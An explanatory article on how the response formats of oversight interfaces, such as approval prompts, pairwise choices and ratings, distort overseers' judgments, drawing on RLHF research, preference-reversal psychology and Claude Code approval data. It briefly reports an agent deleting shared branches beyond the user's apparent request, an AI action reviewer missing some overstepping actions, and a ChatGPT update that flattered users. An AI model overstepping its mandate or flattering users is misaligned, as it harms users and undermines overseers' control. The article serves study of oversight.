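# How the Response Format of an Oversight Interface Changes What Overseers Express

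## What an oversight interface asks for and how an answer can miss the judgment

An *overseer* is a person, or an AI standing in for one, whose judgments developers use to train, evaluate or authorize an AI system. Overseers rarely get to answer in their own words. A worker who compares two chatbot answers clicks on the better one, and a programmer whose AI agent wants to run a command presses a key for yes or no. The *elicitation interface* is everything through which the overseer receives the request and replies, including the question, the layout and the permitted answers. The *response format* is the set of permitted answers, such as accept or reject, a choice of two, or a scale from 1 to 7.

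A judgment can be more complicated than any of these. It can depend on a condition, or apply to one case but not the next. The overseer's *intent* is what they would want done, as far as they have a stable judgment, and the answer is only evidence of it. Sometimes changing only the response format changes the judgment the overseer expresses. That difference is a *format effect*. It is hard to notice afterwards because people who use a training set or a list of permissions see the answer but can no longer ask what the overseer meant by it.

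### Where overseers answer

Much of the feedback that trains language models comes from *pairwise choices*, in which an overseer sees two outputs and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, reproduces several of the screens used to collect this feedback. Anthropic's 2022 screen had a worker talk with the model and then mark a preference between two answers on an eight-point scale with no neutral middle. Arena, a public site that ranks models by its visitors' votes, has a button for a tie. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures at once and record which one the user selects. Developers also collect ratings of single answers, often from 1 to 5, though Lambert reports that they mostly train on comparisons and keep the ratings as additional information. A plain comparison gives *ordinal feedback*, which establishes only which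 output is better, while *cardinal feedback* also establishes by how much.

Ordinary chatbot users can give a simpler answer by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under each reply. Companies use these clicks to compare models and sometimes to train them.

AI agents, which run commands and edit files, need a different kind of answer. An *approval prompt* is a request to accept or reject one proposed action before it runs. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code shows these prompts before most actions that change files, run shell commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it reads the files, writes a plan and waits for the user's decision on the whole plan. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making another mode the default, in which a second AI model checks actions in place of the user. That model is also an overseer, and it has to infer what the user meant from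 what the user typed.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their training feedback comes from people and how much from AI. Lambert also calls the design of these screens "more of an art than a science", because there is little research on how small interface changes affect people's behavior.

### From answers to a reward model

An approval takes effect at once, while a comparison takes effect through a longer process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. Developers begin with a language model already trained to imitate good answers written by people. They have it produce two answers to one prompt, ask an overseer which is better, and repeat this for many prompts. They use the results to train a *reward model*,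 usually a language model whose last layer they replace so that it outputs a single score. A training algorithm then adjusts the original model towards answers with high scores. The algorithm also penalizes movement away from the starting point, because the language model might otherwise drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

Getting from choices to scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

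P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so overseers should pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Training works in reverse, starting from 73 choices of A out of 100 and arriving at scores about one point apart.

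Pairwise data identify only the difference between two answers' scores, as Liu and colleagues point out, so scores of 12 and 11 fit the same choices as scores of −8 and −9. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of dangerous ones can therefore leave identical records. The size of the difference depends on how often overseers choose A, and an overseer who finds A far better contributes the same label as one who barely prefers it. Even when developers ask how strong a preference is, they do not always use that information. Lambert notes that the ratings from Anthropic's eight-point scale went into reward-model training as a binary signal.

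The score also reflects things that nobody set out to measure. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length as factors, along with the overseer's culture and the interface. Training then optimizes against all of them together. Over a large dataset, random errors in single comparisons tend to cancel out, but errors that the interface always produces in the same direction remain.

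### One judgment in four formats

Suppose an agent maintaining a server finds the disk nearly full and asks to delete old log files, the records that programs keep of their own activity. The overseer thinks, "Yes, but only those older than 30 days, and ask again before touching the database." This thought includes consent, a limit on that consent, and an instruction about an action the agent has not yet proposed.

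Suppose the choice is between two plans. Plan A deletes only the logs older than 30 days, then trims the database without asking. Plan B deletes every log and stops before changing the database.

| Response format | A likely answer | What the record contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Accept | Permission for the command as proposed | The age limit and the instruction about the database |
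| Accept or reject | Reject | A refusal of the command | The consent to delete the older logs |
| Choice between two plans | Plan B | B ranks above A | That neither plan was acceptable as written, and why B came out ahead |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 5 | A fairly favorable score for the proposal | What would have made it a 7 |
| Free text | The whole sentence | The consent and both conditions | Whether age runs from a file's creation or its last change, and whether reading the database counts as touching it |

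These distinctions are somewhat less clear in real interfaces. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, it typically offers "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that kind, and "No", and the user can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. An overseer who wants to delete only old log files might choose "Yes" and type "only those older than 30 days." According to Anthropic's documentation, the program runs the action first and passes the comment to the agent after the result, so the recent logs would already be gone. If the overseer chooses "No" instead, the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues with that information. An overseer who agrees on a condition therefore gets a better result by refusing, and anyone who later counts approvals and refusals will record that conditional approval as a refusal.

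Choosing "Don't ask again" makes the recorded answer differ even more from what the overseer thinks. For a shell command, it saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository, so an answer about one cleanup can become a standing permission. The prompt has no place for the instruction about the database, but the settings allow an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code request confirmation whenever a command matches a pattern. The pattern applies only to the text of the command, so a rule that names the usual database program would catch a direct call to it but miss a script that opens the same database by another path.

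Reviewing a plan suits this overseer better. Anthropic lets the user approve a plan and switch to auto mode, approve it but check each edit, or send the agent back with instructions on what to change. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor, so it can include both conditions before the agent deletes any files.

Free text preserves the most, but it leaves the difficulty to whoever has to act on it. A colleague would ask which date counts, while a program that follows instructions has to settle the question without asking. A reward model can learn from the sentence only after a person or a method has turned it into a training signal. Methods for learning from written critiques exist, but Lambert notes in a lecture that developers seldom use them extensively.

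### Four ways an answer can fail

The log-file approval fails because the overseer knows what should happen but the interface has no option for it. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of how preferences vary between media, mentions the most common case, the loss of preference strength in binary labels, but conditions and reasons are lost in the same way. Having to choose the nearest permitted answer can also make overseers who agree appear to disagree. Suppose a hundred overseers all hold the log-file judgment, but fifty care slightly more about the age limit and choose Plan A, while fifty care slightly more about the database and choose Plan B. The Bradley–Terry model fits a difference of zero and treats the two plans as equally good, although all hundred overseers would have preferred, and described, the same third plan.

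The response format can also change the judgment itself. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of psychological research in which people form a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The best-known sign of this is preference reversal, in which someone chooses A over B but rates B higher. An approval prompt for deleting the log files may make an overseer think of the worst the deletion could do, while a rating scale may make them think of how useful a clean disk would be. Each answer then accurately reports what the overseer thought while giving it. A comment field would not help much here, because the overseer would be explaining a judgment that the format had already shaped.

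In other cases the overseer answers well enough, but *the reader infers more than was said*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of development in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, when the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. The AI model that checks actions in auto mode is prone to a related error. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it let 17% through. That is only about nine actions from a small sample, but the kind of error is informative. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether an earlier statement by the user covered the action.

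Developers can also read too much into an answer when they train on it. An overseer may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, and a developer who treats the choice as a mark of correctness will then train for confidence. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it released a ChatGPT update trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. A thumbs-up meant that a user liked a reply, not that the user wanted a more agreeable assistant. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the clicks among several changes that may have combined to cause this. The company concluded that user feedback can favor agreeable answers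 and that it was responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly.

Finally, *there may have been no judgment to report*. Survey researchers use the term *non-attitude* for an answer from someone who has no view on the matter. A person who does not know what the log files are for can still press "Yes", and the record will look the same as an expert's. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They examined cases where one person had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One participant gave a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Of 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences built on the spot.

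The 44 cases entered the analysis because they were inconsistent, so those proportions don't estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The sorting also depended partly on content. For example, an unstable rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a view about. Still, such answers evidently distort aggregate results. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the less consistent half of raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. One possible reason is that careless or empty answers spread across the whole scale and pull the average for a plainly harmful request towards the middle. The researchers leave open whether removing such raters would also produce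 a better reward model.

### Three tests that do not need the true judgment

The simplest way to detect that an answer has missed the overseer's judgment is to ask for the same judgment in two formats, since researchers cannot observe the judgment directly. If the overseer has a stable view and both formats can express it, the answers should agree, and the plan the overseer chooses should also get the higher rating. If the answers conflict, at least one misses the judgment, but the conflict alone does not show which.

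The comparison needs a baseline, because people contradict themselves even when the format stays the same. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person's scores for near-identical material differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or about 20%. A 20% disagreement between choices and ratings may therefore reflect only this inconsistency. To measure it, some overseers have to answer twice in the same format, and only disagreement above that baseline counts as a format effect.

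The items being judged must match too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may read plans more closely, or plans may contain more to object to. A better test would present the same deletion to some users as a command and to others as a plan.

Agreement between formats is weaker evidence than conflict. Neither an accept/reject choice nor a 1–7 rating has room for the 30-day limit, so the two could agree perfectly while both omit it. An overseer who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also answer consistently, but the answers will mislead a developer who meant "emotionally supportive."

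Another way to check is to plant an item whose right answer is known. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Most of these approvals therefore did not express an informed judgment that the command was safe. Anthropic published the figure to support its decision to move users away from manual approval. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so the refusal rate could be higher among people guarding their own work. No group reviewed the same command in another format, so the study cannot separate the effect of the accept/reject format from that of routine or boredom.

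A planted item also has to be unmistakable, which limits what it can test. For the log files, an experimenter could have the overseer write down the 30-day rule and later insert a command that deletes last week's logs. That would test whether the overseer enforces a stated limit, but it would reveal little about conditions the overseer never had a chance to state.

The remaining test compares the outcome with what the person wanted. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 participants a shopping task with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The product details were hidden, so participants had to question a chatbot before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 immediately after the decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. For a chatbot trained on immediate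 feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. The regret rate, which the researchers measured by letting buyers keep or return the product, was 0.64. The first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase had served the participant.

A second chatbot had learned from feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. Participants gave it almost the same immediate rating as the first, 3.69, and rated it 3.71 afterwards, with a regret rate of 0.23. The immediate ratings alone gave no reason to choose between the two systems. A language model acting as a simulated customer provided the training feedback for both chatbots, while the participants in the final study were real people.

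Participants in this experiment used a five-point scale both times, so the fall in their ratings reflects a change in their knowledge, not an effect of the response format. An outcome test detects when an answer misses what someone wanted, whatever the cause, including ignorance of the facts. Attributing the miss to the format requires a comparison in which only the format varies and a record of what the person wanted. The shopping task supplied that record by assigning the requirement in advance, but overseers of AI systems seldom leave one. Financial markets come closer, because clients instruct brokers through a few fixed order types and market prices at the time give a benchmark for the trades they received.

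## Why the same person gives different answers when asked to choose, rate or price

By 1971 psychologists were already asking people to make the same judgment in two formats, usually about bets. Bets work well for this because a few numbers describe them completely, so researchers can change the answer format and be sure the bet stays the same. People often chose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. This is the classic preference reversal, and researchers have spent decades trying to explain or eliminate it.

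### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values (the average payoff over many plays). In each pair, the safer bet offered a high chance of a modest win, and the long shot offered a lower chance of a large one. In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price at which they would sell that ticket.

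Someone who would rather play the safer bet ought to ask a higher price for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safer bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference does not explain this, because students rated their preferences as strong in the choices they later contradicted as in the choices that matched their prices.

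Simple carelessness does not explain the reversals either. Suppose that a proportion p of the students truly prefer the safer bet, and that students misreport their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. These three unknowns determine how often each combination of choice and price should occur. Solving for p from the observed frequencies gives p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. The model comes closest to the data when p is one half, but it then predicts that the two kinds of reversal will be equally common. In 42.5% of responses, students chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, and in 3.1% they did the opposite.

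Nobody played the bets in that experiment. In a later one, 14 students played for real money. They answered each question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final, binding round. The pricing procedure also gave them a reason to answer honestly. After a student named the lowest price they would accept for a bet, a roulette wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as that price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the student played it. Students who misstated their lowest price therefore risked missing a good offer or selling the bet for less than it was worth to them. Eleven of the 14 still reversed, six of them at every opportunity.

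Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student who had reversed on this pair:

| | Safer bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 35/36 to win 400 points | 11/36 to win 1,600 points |
| Chance of losing | 1/36 to lose 100 points | 25/36 to lose 150 points |
| Expected value | About 386 points | About 385 points |
| Times chosen | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Selling prices | 400, 400, 400 | 500, 650, 550 |

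The interviewer asked one participant why he had bid less for a bet he would take every time. He answered that he couldn't bid any higher, because the safer bet could never pay more than 400 points and he had already bid that much. He therefore couldn't use a price in points to express how much he liked a near-certain win. For the long shot, he put his chance of winning at about a third and noted that his bid of 550 was roughly a third of the prize, but he left out the 150 points he would probably lose.

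She then took him through a "money pump". He agreed to pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet, and sell the safer bet back for 401. This left him with no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could start again. He saw the problem and said he might change something, but he would not be happier playing the long shot. Lowering its price to 399 would only make him "look rational", because he was not willing to sell it for that price. The interview ended with the contradiction unresolved.

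### In a casino, and with economists in charge

Students in a laboratory may not try very hard, so for *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) set up a similar game at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran it, and players staked their own money. The 44 people who completed a game included seven casino dealers and a mathematician. Most played for five cents a chip, although one game ended with a loss of $82.75. Among the bets that favored the player, players chose the safer one 229 times and later priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases (81%). They chose the long shot 255 times and later priced the safer bet higher in 25 of those cases (10%).

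The casino experiment also tested two less interesting explanations, that players ask high prices out of a bargaining habit or because a high price makes them more likely to keep the bet and play it. The game therefore included bets that lost money on average, and players said how much they would pay to avoid them. Among these bets, the long shot was the one with the larger possible loss. When players had chosen the long shot over the other bet, they still offered more to avoid it in 76% of cases. Players who were bargaining, or who just wanted to play, would have offered as little as possible.

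The result troubled economists because their theory of choice assumes *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compares this assumption to physical measurement, where different ways of weighing two objects should agree on which is heavier. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Grether and Plott, 1979) reports experiments with stronger incentives and stricter controls. Grether and Plott expected these changes to remove the reversals or at least greatly reduce them, according to *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2015), but the reversals persisted.

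### Why prices and choices favor different bets

The original explanation was *anchoring*. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people asked for a price start from the amount they could win, because it is also an amount of money. They suggested that people then adjust it downwards for everything else, but not far enough. The safer bet in the interview hardly needs adjusting, since its expected value of 386 is close to its prize of 400. The long shot needs a reduction from 1,600 to 385, and the student stopped at 550. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the two chances of winning and the two prizes directly.

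An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this account. More students priced the long shot above the safer bet when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize had no relation to their choices. The difference between the possible losses correlated at 0.82 with choices but did not affect prices. These students named the most they would pay to play a bet, while the sellers in the first experiment named the least they would accept for it. The students reversed less often than the sellers, so even two questions about money can produce different results.

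Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, proposed a broader principle, *scale compatibility*. A feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer, partly because converting between units takes effort and partly because the answer scale draws attention to matching features. They asked 77 students to predict the stock-market value of 12 companies from two facts, the previous year's value in dollars and the company's rank by profit. Half answered in dollars and half with a rank. The dollar figure had a relative weight of 0.64 in the dollar predictions and 0.32 in the rank predictions, although both groups had the same information and were predicting the same thing.

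Anchoring probably contributes to this, but it cannot be the only cause. In another test, students had no number to adjust because they only picked which of two classmates would do better in a history course. Those asked who would get the higher grade picked the one with the better earlier grade 56% of the time, compared with 49% for those asked who would rank higher. The difference is small, but anchoring is unlikely to explain it. For bets, compatibility also predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money. Reversals fell from 41% with money prizes to 24% with prizes such as cinema passes and a trip to Hawaii.

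Suppose a bet offers a chance P of winning X dollars. Its value can be modeled as P × X^α when people choose and P × X^β when they set a price. If money counts for more in pricing than in choosing, β should be larger than α, and it was for 87% of 179 people.

A 35/36 chance of $4 and an 11/36 chance of $16 have equal value when the exponent on the payoff is about 0.83. Someone whose exponent is 0.7 when choosing (α) and 0.95 when pricing (β) will therefore choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. The formula also implies that pricing inflates long shots far more than safer bets, which agrees with the finding that overpriced long shots cause most reversals.

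Compatibility alone cannot explain the results of another experiment, in which 200 students judged the same bets in several ways. One was *matching*, which means filling in a missing number so that two options become equally attractive. A student might see a 35/36 chance of $4 and have to say what chance of $16 would be just as good. If the answer is above 11/36, the student must prefer the safer bet to a long shot that offers only 11/36. For this pair, the share of answers that favored the safer bet depended heavily on the question:

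| What students had to give | Share favoring the safer bet |
|---|---|
| A choice between the two bets | 80% |
| The chance of winning that would make them equal | 79% |
| The prize that would make them equal | 54% |
| A separate price for each bet | 29% |

Compatibility explains why people favor the bet with the better chance when they fill in a chance, and the bet with the better prize when they fill in a prize. It doesn't explain why they favored the better-chance bet about as often when choosing as when filling in a chance. Choosing involves filling in neither, so compatibility predicts a result between the two. The averages over all 12 pairs had the same pattern, with people favoring the better-chance bet 76% of the time when choosing, 73% when filling in a chance, 49% when filling in a prize, and 37% when pricing.

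Slovic and colleagues attributed the extra preference for the safer bet to the *prominence effect*, which Tversky and colleagues had demonstrated earlier. Under this effect, an option's most important feature counts for more when people choose than when they match. People can choose by asking which option is better on what matters most, while matching requires them to work out how much of one feature makes up for having less of another. To apply this to bets, Slovic and colleagues had to assume that people consider the chance of winning more important than the prize. They admit they saw no reason to expect this before they had the results, although other studies had found that the chance of winning dominates people's ratings of bets.

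The prominence effect has better support outside gambling. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993), Fischer and Hawkins had people compare options that differed in two respects, such as price and quality. People more often favored the option that was better in the more important respect when they chose between options, or said how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched options or priced them. Ratings fell in between. In these riskless decisions, the prominence effect was much stronger than the effect of scale compatibility.

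Comparing two chatbot answers is more like comparing price and quality than pricing a gamble. If the prominence effect carries over, an overseer who cares most about accuracy will give it more weight when picking the better answer than when deciding how much accuracy to give up for a clearer explanation. A reward model trained on the choices would then give accuracy more weight than the overseer does when deliberately weighing it against clarity. This prediction comes from experiments on other kinds of options, and other features of a question can have different effects. For example, asking which option to reject may draw attention to faults.

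### Judging one option alone or two together

Asking people to price options instead of choosing between them changes both the answer scale and the number of options they see at once. One of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed pointed to the second change, saying that his assessment of the long shot had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something."

In the 1990s, the psychologist Christopher Hsee studied this difference between *joint evaluation* and *separate evaluation* using the same scale for both. In his best-known example, people said how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one. Among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller, undamaged dictionary would pay more. Hsee argued that some features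 are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.

But separate evaluation does not seem to be the main cause of the classic reversals. Slovic and colleagues tested this with delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Students chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time. A new group then rated each payment by itself, from 0 to 20, instead of pricing it. These students chose the earlier payment 75% of the time and rated it higher 76% of the time. Only 11% of responses were reversals between rating and choice, compared with 52% between price and choice. If seeing one option at a time caused the reversals, the ratings should have differed from the choices just as the prices had.

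The two results are compatible. People can judge a sum of money or a date on its own, so adding a second option changes little. They need a comparison to judge the number of entries in a dictionary, and the same is true of many qualities of an AI's answer. An overseer who rates one summary of a long report will notice a spelling mistake but may not notice that the summary leaves out an important finding. If a second summary includes the finding, the omission becomes obvious.

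Side-by-side comparison is not always the better format, because it also exposes small differences in length or layout that a user who reads only one answer would never notice. Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, while overseers who make pairwise choices see two, so training can reward differences that matter only when answers are compared. Ratings and choices of AI outputs disagree for other reasons too, including how people use the rating scale.

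### Random choice and experience

Lichtenstein and Slovic's algebra ruled out errors that occur at the same rate whichever bet someone prefers, but real inconsistency can be more complicated. Many people have no exact price for a bet, only a range of amounts within which they sometimes take the money and sometimes the bet. That range can be wider for a long shot. People also have more room to overprice a long shot, since nobody can sensibly ask more than $4 for a safer bet that pays at most $4. Loomes and Pogrebna show that this random variation can produce lopsided patterns even in people whose underlying preferences are consistent.

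To find out how much this explains, they inferred each bet's value from repeated choices. In their second experiment, 184 people chose several times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12, and between each bet and various guaranteed sums. A bet's value was the sum at which the person chose the bet about half the time. By this measure, only 13 people (7%) reversed. The same people also valued the bets directly, by moving a slider to the amount they considered as good as the bet. The slider always started at zero, and the instructions did not mention buying or selling. With the slider values, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other.

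Random variation cannot explain most reversals. The researchers used each person's median valuation, which should have canceled out much of the randomness, and 85 people chose the safer bet all eight times while valuing the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay. The average value of the long shot was £18.32 when people set it on the slider and £6.55 when it was inferred from their choices. Collins and James (2015) attribute more to randomness and argue that it and the response format together explain reversals.

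People were also consistent within each format. Those who gave one long shot a high value on the slider usually did the same for another, with a rank correlation of 0.915. The correlation between a long shot's slider value and its value from choices was only 0.165. A developer who tests an interface by asking the same question twice could therefore get stable answers without learning whether another format would reverse them.

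Another possible explanation is that people choose one bet but price the other higher because they have never seen how the bets turn out. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used one of Grether and Plott's pairs, a 35/36 chance of $4 and an 11/36 chance of $16, each with a small possible loss. Some students watched the experimenters play each bet ten times before answering. Under the original pricing procedure, students who chose the safer bet after this demonstration asked an average of $5.42 for it and $4.04 for the riskier one, so on average their prices agreed with their choices. Without the demonstration, the averages were $3.57 and $4.02. A simpler pricing procedure gave similar results.

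Kim and Hoffman conclude that experience virtually eliminates the reversals, but their data support a weaker claim. Of the 37 students who chose the safer bet after the demonstration, 15 still priced the long shot higher. After the demonstration, students priced the safer bet at $5.42 on average, which is more than it could pay. Without the demonstration, they priced it at $3.57, close to its expected value of $3.86. The demonstration brought the rankings by choice and by price closer together, but partly by making students overprice the safer bet.

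Feedback after each decision also has mixed effects. Kim and Hoffman cite one study in which repeated decisions with feedback removed the usual preference reversals, and another in which feedback removed them in the early rounds but then produced reversals in the opposite direction.

### What is left to preserve if questions create preferences

Many psychologists conclude from these experiments that people construct at least some preferences while answering. In a report on his research, Tversky called the effect of question format perhaps the main observation that requires this view. The view also leads to an objection to the idea of preserving an overseer's intent. If the student in the interview had no ranking of the two bets until someone asked for one, there was nothing for a format to misrepresent, and a developer might as well use the cheapest format.

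The objection is right about some judgments, but the same experiments show limits to what a format can change. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, 71% of choices favored the long shot over a guaranteed £4, and 15% favored it over £11. People were responding to what the options offered, even though their answers varied.

Reversals of the classic kind also need a trade-off between qualities. In the formula above, a bet with both a better chance and a bigger prize has the higher value for any positive exponent, so changing the weight of money cannot reverse the order. Similarly, if one AI answer is better in every respect that matters to the overseer, changing the weights will not make the overseer prefer the other, as long as the overseer can recognize the differences. A format can do the most damage when the better answer depends on how much one quality matters relative to another.

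Overseers also form some judgments before they are asked. The overseer who wanted to delete only log files older than 30 days had that limit in mind before the approval prompt appeared. If the interface gives the overseer no way to express that limit, the information is lost, even if the overseer formed other preferences only when asked.

For real trade-offs, one option is to show people the conflict and let them decide what to keep. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this with the 11 students who had reversed in the experiment with real money. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the money pump, and two refused. The changed answers may be better evidence of what those students wanted, but the interviewer became increasingly directive when they resisted, so some may have given in. An overseer who sees two conflicting answers should be free to change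 either one or to say that the trade-off remains open. Someone who has thought about the trade-off and remains torn is different from someone with a non-attitude.

Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either choices or prices the true preference. The interviewed student's answers suggest that this question may not always need settling, because each answer is a usable instruction on its own. He wants to play the safer bet, and he doesn't want to sell the long shot for less than about 550 points. Following each answer in the situation it was about can preserve his intent. The money pump works because he will act on both answers in sequence, so someone managing a series of trades for him would first have to ask him to resolve the conflict. But someone who only has to pick a bet for him, and knows only his prices, would give him the long shot, which he turned down three times.

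## Accept or reject: what an approval tells us

Psychologists studying bets could ask the same person for a choice and then a price, and compare the two. An AI agent's approval prompt usually appears once and accepts only a yes or a no. The command runs as soon as the overseer agrees, so the approval is often the only evidence that a person thought the command was safe. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the same person would have approved. An approval from someone who approves almost everything, including dangerous commands, is weak evidence.

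### Commands and plans

In Anthropic's August 2026 data, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of plans. An earlier Anthropic article put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful user would also approve. But partly because users reject plans so much more often, it still takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

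Plans contain more to object to than single commands, and this could have a large effect on approval rates. If users objected to 3% of individual steps, independently of each other, and rejected any plan with at least one objectionable step, they would approve a 16-step plan about 61% of the time (0.97^16) and reject it 39% of the time. Users could therefore read commands and plans equally carefully and still produce both of Anthropic's figures.

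Plans also give people more information to base a decision on. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, compared how agents ask for approval. Plans and previews of file edits provided the most information, while most prompts in commercial products showed one line of raw command. A user who cannot tell from that line what will happen has little basis for refusing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

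Rejecting a plan is also milder than refusing a command. Anthropic's option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", so choosing it requests a revision. Someone who sends a plan back twice and approves the third version has rejected two plans out of three, even though they wanted the task done all along.

Finally, the 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. The net effect on the figure is hard to determine. Users who exempt routine commands should see riskier prompts on average, which would make 97% more worrying. But the most impatient users bypass the prompts and so aren't counted, which may leave a more careful group.

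### A dangerous command among routine ones

In ordinary use, nobody knows which approved commands were dangerous. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, avoided this problem by planting one dangerous command in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

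Approving may have become a habit over the session, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. To rule out the second explanation, the experimenters would have had to choose at random when the dangerous command appeared, and Anthropic does not report whether they did.

Programmers' own reports are consistent with habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate. One interviewee described seeing similar requests again and again until "I stopped caring". *From Delegation to Action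 Approval* (2026) cites older research in which attention to security warnings also declined with repetition.

Users who approve actions less carefully can still oversee the agent in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said that they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, and 52.3% said that they check the result at the end. An approval rate does not capture these judgments because users express them outside the approval step.

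The survey also supports the earlier caution that people guarding their own work might refuse more often than Anthropic's testers did. About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

Anthropic justified making auto mode the default with the testers' results and a regrading of real sessions for harm that users had not requested. Auto mode's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the human testers approved. The testers blocked 6 that it allowed. A gap this wide would probably remain after some correction for how little the testers had at stake. However, the planted commands were all clearly dangerous, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

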